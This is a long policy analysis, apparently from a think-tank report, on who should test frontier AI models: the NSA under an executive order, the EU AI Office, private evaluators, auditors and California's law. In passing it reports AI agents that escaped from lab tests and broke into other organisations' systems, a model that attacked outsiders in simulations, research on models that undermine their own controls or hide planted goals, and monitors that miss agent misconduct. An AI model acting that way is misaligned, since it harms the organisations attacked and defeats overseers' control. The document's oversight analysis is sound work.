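The NSA also has a duty to defend American systems, so it has reasons to disclose flaws as well as to keep them secret. But it weighs those reasons privately, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose well. Britain has partly dealt with this by giving GCHQ a public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes warnings and advice, though the centre still belongs to the same agency as Britain's code-breakers.

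### What Executive Order 14409 says

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, moved the United States towards placing its testers in an intelligence agency. Section 3 covers frontier models and divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) | The national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, and Commerce (through NIST's director) |
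| Make the "determination" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science and technology assistant, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials |
| Design a voluntary framework | The same three departments, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Select trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret has some advantages, because it stops developers from training a model on the questions and attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most.

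The director's "determination" most naturally means deciding whether a particular model has reached the threshold, but the wording could also give the director the final say on the threshold itself. NIST has a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the framework, but the order does not guarantee it a role in the determination. The order does not mention CAISI.

Under the framework, developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They may also give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are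 too narrow or if the time is too short.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The provision does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

The review may be less voluntary than the text suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name them. If his account is right, the NSA has more influence over releases in practice than it has under section 3.

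### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline for the framework expired on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended meetings about it.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that various administration officials would review models under the framework, with no single agency in charge. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly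 ready for release.

A nearly finished model is the right one to test if the government wants to know what customers will receive, but the company may have used it internally for months before the test.

The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they were working largely from memory. In September they still did not know how to engage the government before a release, who would review their models, or exactly which models counted. One source said the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making a frontier model.

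Testers can justify keeping a benchmark secret to protect the test. They can't justify hiding the name of the reviewing office from the companies under review, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model needs to know whom to call, even outside working hours.

The framework also leaves out open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The government therefore still needs a tester outside the framework for those models.

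### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a second document, on how the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies should use AI themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to give their staff wide access to the leading frontier models "without delay". It also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so they can adopt new models quickly.

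The memorandum would help testing by calling for secure computing facilities, joint exercises with companies to probe models for weaknesses and, if money is available, an AI test range for national security work. The director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Two White House officials review the methods before publication, and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

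However, testing under the memorandum has a different purpose from CAISI's. It checks whether an AI system will work reliably for soldiers and spies and stay under their control, while CAISI checks whether attackers could use a model to do harm. Officials applying the memorandum might welcome a model that is excellent at hacking, but the same model might alarm them under the order. The NSA has a large part in both the memorandum and the order.

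The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure no company can disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Waivers of up to a year are possible, including for testing. If a developer refuses to let the military use its model in some way, the government could therefore be both a dissatisfied customer and the judge of whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then have reason to doubt a bad test result, even if it was correct.

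Trump's memorandum is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention NIST or CAISI. The agencies can develop classified test methods without showing them to the civilian testers who might use them.

### What a cyber-only benchmark leaves out

It makes sense to start with hacking because the evidence of danger is strongest there, computers can score most of the tests, and defenders can use the results immediately. General-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together, so a model that reaches a high cyber threshold probably needs biological and chemical testing too.

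Specialised models are less likely to follow this pattern. A model trained to design proteins could give dangerous biological help but be useless at hacking, so it would never reach the threshold. A general-purpose model might also improve sharply at chemistry between two releases without improving much at hacking. The framework's broader phrase, "national security risks", could cover both cases, but neither the framework nor the order is known to include a biological or chemical benchmark.

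An ability score also doesn't measure how a model tends to behave. A hacking benchmark could easily have rated Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 alike, although UK AISI found that Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often in simulations. Nor would it show how well a model's safeguards stop a customer from using its abilities, which was the main technical question about Fable 5 in June.

The order allows the government to run other tests during its 30 days with a model, although developers can negotiate limits on how the government uses their models. CAISI can also continue its own biological and chemical tests under its agreements with companies. But if CAISI found that a model had dangerous biological capabilities, that finding would not make it a covered model or require anyone in the NSA or the White House to respond.

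### Who checks the NSA?

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It says this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch mistakes. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, dangerous models will fall below it, and the people who see those results will be the ones who chose the threshold.

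The order limits the NSA's freedom by making two other departments share in designing the benchmark and by requiring consultation with CISA and NIST. But the director can ignore the officials consulted, and none of them has to rerun the test or put a disagreement in writing.

The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Contractors run these centres, but the government pays for them and has a long-term relationship with each one. Agencies use them for research that neither government staff nor ordinary companies can do as well, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) lists independent, objective technical advice among their presumed benefits. The federation suggests four candidates:

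- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The Pentagon would choose qualified centres to assess the models and the standards, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, already separates assessment from approval. An extra assessor takes time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts.

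The centres would be largely independent of AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Their independence from the NSA is more doubtful. The federation points out that they already work with "the very agencies" that the order puts in charge of benchmarking. A centre that depends on Pentagon money may hesitate to tell a Pentagon agency that its threshold is wrong.

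A second assessor is also less useful if it copies the first one's methods. Suppose the NSA and the research centre each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous model in a hundred will get past both. If the centre just reruns the NSA's benchmark, it will make many of the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to one in ten. The centre should therefore design some of its own tests, and a second agency should pay for the work and receive any written disagreement.

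The federation also proposes that NIST publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This is the easier of its two proposals to carry out. The criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack a network, and they would help a rural hospital or a small bank find out whether it could get early access to a model that might help repair its systems.

### The encryption findings

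In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. This is the best example of a danger that needed an intelligence agency's expertise.

The findings were public at first. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

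According to VandeHei, AI companies had been in private talks with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

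VandeHei says that the administration then asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had made such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both accounts could be right if the request came from another part of the administration, but the public record does not show whether it did.

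On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

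The NSA was the right agency to consult because someone had to judge whether a mathematical weakness could become a working attack, how soon, and which government systems it would affect, and the NSA has specialists in all three questions. The companies also informed CAISI, but neither VandeHei nor the joint statement describes anything CAISI did with the information.

The case is weaker evidence for making the NSA the main tester. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and no government benchmark prompted them to report them. A benchmark made of ordinary hacking tasks might not have detected this ability. The remedy, NIST's standards for quantum-resistant encryption, also came from a science agency, and the companies say the findings do not affect those standards. Companies around the world have to adopt them, and many would be reluctant to rely on standards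 that a code-breaking agency had written in secret.

Secrecy also made the public warning harder to understand. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. On the Monday, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on quantum-resistant encryption, and independent cryptographers could say that it was impractical. They could not assess the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning in the same way, because the companies had withheld the methods. Withholding them was probably right, since many people still depend on the older encryption, but the public had to rely on officials and companies to judge the danger.

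This time the NSA warned the public about the discovery, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. That counts against the fear that it would always put code-breaking first, though nobody outside government can tell whether it held anything back.

### The centre of government

An institute in the prime minister's office or the White House can raise a danger directly with the people who coordinate departments. Some supporters of bringing CAISI closer to the White House also hope it would gain prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

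Critics quoted in the same report worry that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. A government could also exaggerate the danger of a model from a company it disliked. In both cases the testers would be working for people with an immediate political interest in the results.

Keeping CAISI at NIST has not protected it from politics. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days as its head, and the administration later stopped its reports. A move to the centre of government would make this kind of interference easier. Britain's experience doesn't yet show how much difference the move makes, because UK AISI has been at the centre only since July 2026.

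Offices that serve a president or prime minister spend much of their time on that week's crisis, and their priorities change when the leader does. A good biology test, however, can take months to prepare. An institute in such an office would need a fixed budget and its own programme of work, or its specialists would spend their time writing briefings instead of testing models.

### An energy department or a standalone agency

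The US Department of Energy is the best host for testing AI models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, because it has staff and computers that NIST and the White House lack. Its weapons laboratories employ cleared scientists who know which parts of a nuclear design are secret, and its supercomputers can run large open-weight models.

The Department of Energy has nuclear expertise, but most of an institute's current work is on other risks. Nuclear expertise does not help a tester decide whether an AI agent has cheated on a hacking task. The department also has its own plans for using AI in national security. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the department. Letting its laboratories run the nuclear tests would be simpler than moving CAISI into the department to run all the others.

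Lawmakers have also discussed housing the testers in the State Department, which has diplomatic expertise, or the Pentagon. The Pentagon would be a poor choice because it buys a lot of AI and had a serious dispute with Anthropic in 2026 over how it could use the company's models. If Pentagon testers had then called Fable dangerous, many people would have suspected a grudge even if the test was sound.

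A standalone agency would have its own budget and director, and would not belong to a department that promotes industry or uses AI as a weapon. But it would have to handle its own finance, legal work, recruitment and security, which a host department now provides. If this took 20 people at $200,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year, which is 40% of CAISI's $10 million from Congress but 4% of a $100 million budget. A standalone agency therefore makes sense only after a large increase in funding. It would also have no cabinet member to defend it in a dispute.

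The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a compromise, a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would develop tests and benchmarks, and it would help CAISI with recruitment because it could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office. It would still depend on Commerce for funding and on other agencies for intelligence.

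### Dividing the work

In a divided arrangement, a civilian institute tests the models and security agencies tell it what attackers need. UK AISI already works roughly this way with GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI's mission also includes working with the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409 reverses the roles for hacking, since the NSA makes the determination and NIST has only a consulting role.

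A civilian institute is better for most tests, because it can get access to secrets through a few cleared employees, while an intelligence agency cannot easily gain a reputation for openness. Tests involving nuclear weapon designs and attacks on encryption are exceptions, because the correct answers may be secret. In those fields the security agency or weapons laboratory should run the test and give the institute the result.

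In the hospital example, an intelligence agency could tell two cleared testers that gangs usually fail when they try to move from one type of computer to another. The testers would then use only public information to build a practice network with the same obstacle. Their uncleared colleagues could run the models on it without knowing why it mattered. Afterwards, the agency would say whether the results changed its view of the threat.

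This works only if the agency talks to the testers before they choose their tasks. A few people on each side should have permanent clearances and meet regularly, even when no model is about to be released.

One named official should receive the institute's report unedited, together with any disagreement from the security agency. The same official should settle disputes over how long to keep software flaws secret, so that the part of an agency that might exploit a flaw does not decide alone.

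The intelligence agency's classification review of the institute's reports needs a time limit. For example, the agency might have ten working days to object to a draft, after which the institute could publish it unless the agency had given a written reason for each passage it wanted to remove. This would protect real secrets without letting an unfinished review hold up a report indefinitely.

The institute also needs enough money and staff to run difficult tests itself. With $10 million a year, CAISI cannot check much of what the NSA tells it, and officials who have to decide quickly will go to the agency that already has an answer.

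## How does an institute's mandate compare with those of other evaluators?

Government institutes do only part of the testing of a frontier model. The developer's own staff start testing months before the institutes do. Private organisations may also test the model, such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. In September 2026, six companies promised in a White House accord to hire outside auditors as well. The European Union's AI Office, a regulator, can order a developer to give testers access to its model.

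In the table, the auditor column describes the White House accord and the regulator column describes the AI Office.

| | Institute (UK AISI, CAISI) | Developer's own team | Private evaluator | Auditor hired by the developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | Donors, grants or clients | The developer | Taxpayers |
| Access | What the developer agrees to | Potentially everything | What the developer agrees to, sometimes inside its offices | What the contract allows | What it orders, up to weights and staff-level access |
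| Risks covered | Mainly national security; in the UK also loss of control | Those the company lists, plus legal duties | Its speciality, such as autonomy or deception | Whether the company's controls work | "Systemic" risks under EU law |
| What it may publish | What ministers, secrecy rules and agreements allow | What the company chooses, plus legal minimums | What its agreement allows | What the contract allows | Findings without business secrets |
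| Whom it informs | Ministers, security agencies, the developer | The company's managers | The developer, often the public | A committee of the company's board | The European Commission |
| After a bad result | Advice; the developer decides | The company can fix or delay the model | Nothing automatic | The board should see to a fix; no penalty | Orders to fix or withdraw the model, and fines |

An evaluator is most useful if it has deep access, independence from the developer and some way to ensure that a bad result has consequences. Only the AI Office has all three in law, but in early December 2026 it was still at the stage of asking companies questions.

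An organisation can belong in more than one column. METR is a private evaluator that may also serve as a company's auditor under the accord, and the AI Office can appoint private experts to test models on its behalf.

### Developers' own teams

Most information about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the forum's members, which are leading AI developers, usually have an internal team assess first what a model can do and then whether the company's protections are strong enough. Outside testers can confirm or add to either assessment.

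A developer's own evaluators can test a model halfway through training, know what data it was trained on, and can run another thousand tests without asking permission. Their company can also act on the results immediately, as OpenAI did when it limited the release of GPT-6 Astra. An institute with the same test result would have had to persuade OpenAI to limit the release.

But the company also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides how much to publish. A safety team that recommends a three-month delay is asking its employer to give up three months of sales. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI restricts this freedom a little, though the company still does most of the testing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must write a safety framework before releasing a model, and the framework must state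 what will trigger an evaluation and who is responsible for what.

### Private evaluators

A small private group can specialise more easily than an institute that has to cover hacking, biology and chemistry. METR, for example, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings.

Until recently, these groups often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and so had the same blind spots as an institute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving evaluators the same access as the developer's employees. This change would also bring Apollo more work.

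Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will study whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

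That is two person-years of work on one risk at one company. CAISI could hardly spare six specialists for one developer for that long.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements give less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. Apollo itself describes its access as "scoped", which supports this criticism.

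OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers need that information to tell whether evaluators who report no problems had enough access to find any.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed in September 2026, says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also says frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. That last condition may be hard to meet as the field grows. For example, the evaluator Apollo also offers a monitoring tool, Watcher, and a large sale to a company it was evaluating would break the rule.

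When a private evaluator finds a problem, no action follows automatically. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the approach "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims. For example, if a company claims that its monitor would catch an agent sabotaging its code, evaluators can attempt such sabotage themselves. A company would find it harder to dismiss evidence that its claim is false than a general expression of concern.

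### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the Commission when they know they are building one. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that such models could cause. The code of practice names four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
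- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation of people

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. According to the European Commission, the AI Office received information from developers during that year and held technical discussions with them about improving their practices. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines.

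The Act allows an evaluation when a company's answers are not enough to show whether it is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires an order for access to specify what the company must provide and by when. The order can cover the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. A company that refuses can be fined for the refusal itself.

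The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of testers' activity, as far as is needed to keep the evaluation confidential. UK AISI and CAISI have no legal right to require this. Switching off logging would let European testers use confidential questions on the company's own system, but it would also make misuse harder to spot.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. A company gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined.

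The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests that a company has broken the Act, the Commission can temporarily keep the model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

### Its outside experts

The AI Office has several sources of outside help. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose job includes model testing. The office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, who may know about problems that model tests would not reveal.

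The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel, and the developer may object if it thinks they are unqualified or not independent. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

That rule could make it hard to hire the people with the most relevant experience. If Apollo's four months at OpenAI began in mid-November, its contract would count against it until about March 2028. The Commission only has to consider such contracts, so it could still appoint Apollo, but OpenAI's competitors might object to an evaluator that had recently worked there.

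The office also wants to judge the evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop about scoring them on qualifications and independence. A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators. Questions in the Commission's *Call for participants* include what evaluators should be allowed to publish and on what grounds a company could remove or delay material. If the office turns the answers into firm criteria, companies will have less freedom to choose a lenient evaluator.

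### Its record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

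The requests that drew the most attention concerned the agents that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news report, had reported the requests by 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, says that the office wrote to the two companies because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

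*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

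Any investigation will raise a legal problem. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code of practice supports that view, because its duties apply throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the companies successfully argued that the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little power over internal testing, when these incidents happened.

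The office may also lack the people to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the advocacy group Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed an open letter, summarised by Uuk, stating that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves and asking the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

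UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models but cannot order a company to do anything. The AI Office can obtain a company's weights by law, but it has no comparable public record of testing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page voluntary accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

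1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
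4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that fixes happen.

Banks and other large companies use similar layers so that several groups of people have a chance to catch a mistake. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board, and no layer includes a report to CAISI or any other part of government.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

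This order is awkward for the auditors because a company can hire them a month before the standards exist, and the company itself writes the standards. Auditors also have no deadline, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December has kept its promise even if the audit takes two years.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding, and its text says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the December meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make it easier to see when a company has broken its commitments. Companies also have reason to avoid annoying the administration after its June order against Anthropic.

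OpenAI appears to have met the auditor deadline early, since it presents its November agreements with Apollo, METR and the others as fulfilling the accord. But Apollo's pilot concerns models that undermine human control, not biological misuse, so another assessor would have to check whether OpenAI's protections against such misuse work.

The word "auditor" can describe very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. The accord's deadlines do not commit companies to any particular level.

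### What an auditor can check, and what an institute can

An auditor inside a company can find out whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose a company says publicly that its monitor catches 95% of serious misconduct by internal AI agents, and an institute confirms the figure using sample records from the company. An auditor with access to the company's logs might discover that the monitor covers only 60% of the agents' work. If serious misconduct is equally common in the rest, the monitor catches 57% of serious misconduct overall (0.6 × 0.95).

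An auditor can also return in three months to see whether the company has fixed the problem. It can interview staff, read incident records, and check whether managers overruled the safety team. An institute could do these things only if the company invited it in.

Deeper access can also reveal problems in the model itself. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. One planted goal is weak evidence for a general rule, but most outside testers, like the team that failed, can only query the model.

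An institute can also build tests around intelligence that an auditor isn't cleared to see, test open-weight models from Chinese developers that would never invite an American auditor, and run the same test on several companies' models. CAISI has agreements with five developers, including Microsoft, which did not sign the accord. If six auditors each reported that a different company's controls were working, a minister still couldn't tell which company was safest, because the auditors would have used different standards.

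The developer also chooses its auditor and can replace it when the contract ends, but it cannot replace an institute. Although the developer can stop giving an institute early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute can still test the model after release if the model is on general sale.

### California's law

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires companies to disclose outside assessment but not to arrange it, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, these large developers must publish their risk assessments before deploying a model and disclose how involved third-party evaluators were.

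California's SB 53 requires developers' safety frameworks to also assess catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Most pre-release testing doesn't cover these risks. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

An earlier bill would have required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its restrictions were too broad and out of step with the pace of the technology, Lawfare reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, the state might enforce the new law only in fairly extreme cases.

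In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of the law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues. They say the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. They call the law a "critical first step" but say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

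So far California has done more to support trust in companies' reports than to verify them. An official who wants to check a company's claim that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons has to find someone able to test it. Under the law, the official can find out whether an outsider has already tried, but the law doesn't provide a tester or access to the model. California is also working on a framework that would show businesses which third-party assessors they can use, according to CIO Dive. Singer and colleagues report that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so those states may face the same shortage of qualified testers.

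### Which tasks need a government

Only a government can decide who may test models against classified information about weapons and attackers. It can bring in cleared contractors, but it has to supply the information and supervise its use.

Warning other agencies is mostly a government task. A private evaluator can tell a software maker about a flaw, but it may have promised the AI developer confidentiality, and it has no secure channel to a foreign ministry or a power company. A hospital may not know whether to believe a private evaluator's warning that an AI model can break into its network, but would find the same warning harder to ignore if it came from the National Cyber Security Centre.

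Governments are well placed to compare developers, but others can too. METR already applies the same tests to models from different companies, and anyone can compare released products. Comparing unreleased models, versions without safeguards or internal procedures is harder, because companies don't want a shared evaluator to leak their secrets to rivals. Accounting firms manage this risk by using separate teams for competing clients, and AI auditors could eventually do the same. Governments still have an advantage because they don't lose a client when they rank a company last.

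For other work, an institute has no special advantage. Developers are best placed to test models during training, and embedded evaluators are better at checking how a company supervises its internal agents. Specialists such as Apollo may understand deceptive behaviour better than a government generalist, and companies or universities can run standard tests of coding and science at least as well. An institute's advantage in attacking safeguards is less clear, because UK AISI has been very good at it but most of that work depends more on skill and time than on state secrets.

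An institute short of money could therefore leave routine tests to others and check a random sample of their results. Suppose a developer reports 100 test results and five are wrong. If the institute repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. Repeating 30 raises the chance to about 84%, for less than a third of the cost of repeating all 100. The developer must not know beforehand which tests the institute will choose, and must keep the tested version of the model available.

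The institute would also need the original testers to record their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Institutes have begun to work on this together. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

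## Can an institute stay independent of the companies and of ministers?

Companies can influence an institute even though it has no clients to lose. A developer can stop giving it early access, and many of its testers come from the companies whose models they test. Ministers can redirect it, stop its reports or leave it without a director. Even an institute outside any ministry would still depend on the companies, because it would need OpenAI's consent, for example, to test an unreleased OpenAI model.

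### How access could soften a finding

An institute can soften its reports to protect its access to a company's models even if the company never threatens it. Suppose an institute tests ten models a year from one developer, and its director thinks a harsh report carries a 10% chance of losing access for two years. The expected loss is two evaluations (0.1 × 20). The director might decide in good faith that those two evaluations are worth more to the public than one blunt sentence, and change "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards could be stronger". If the institute softens every report this way, readers can no longer tell weak safeguards from strong ones.

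Access can also affect which tests take place, since testers might avoid proposing experiments they expect the company to refuse. A company that checks a draft for trade secrets can also ask for other changes. When the results appear in the company's system card, the company decides how much to include.

Staff have personal interests too. A tester who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it or hope to return. But former employees know where a company's own testing is weak, so an institute that refused to hire them would test models less well.

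UK AISI has shown little public sign of softening its findings. It published its critical results on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while its early access to American models was in doubt because of a White House request. That request, which also covered OpenAI, explains Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests better than the idea that Anthropic was punishing the institute for publicising the July attack.

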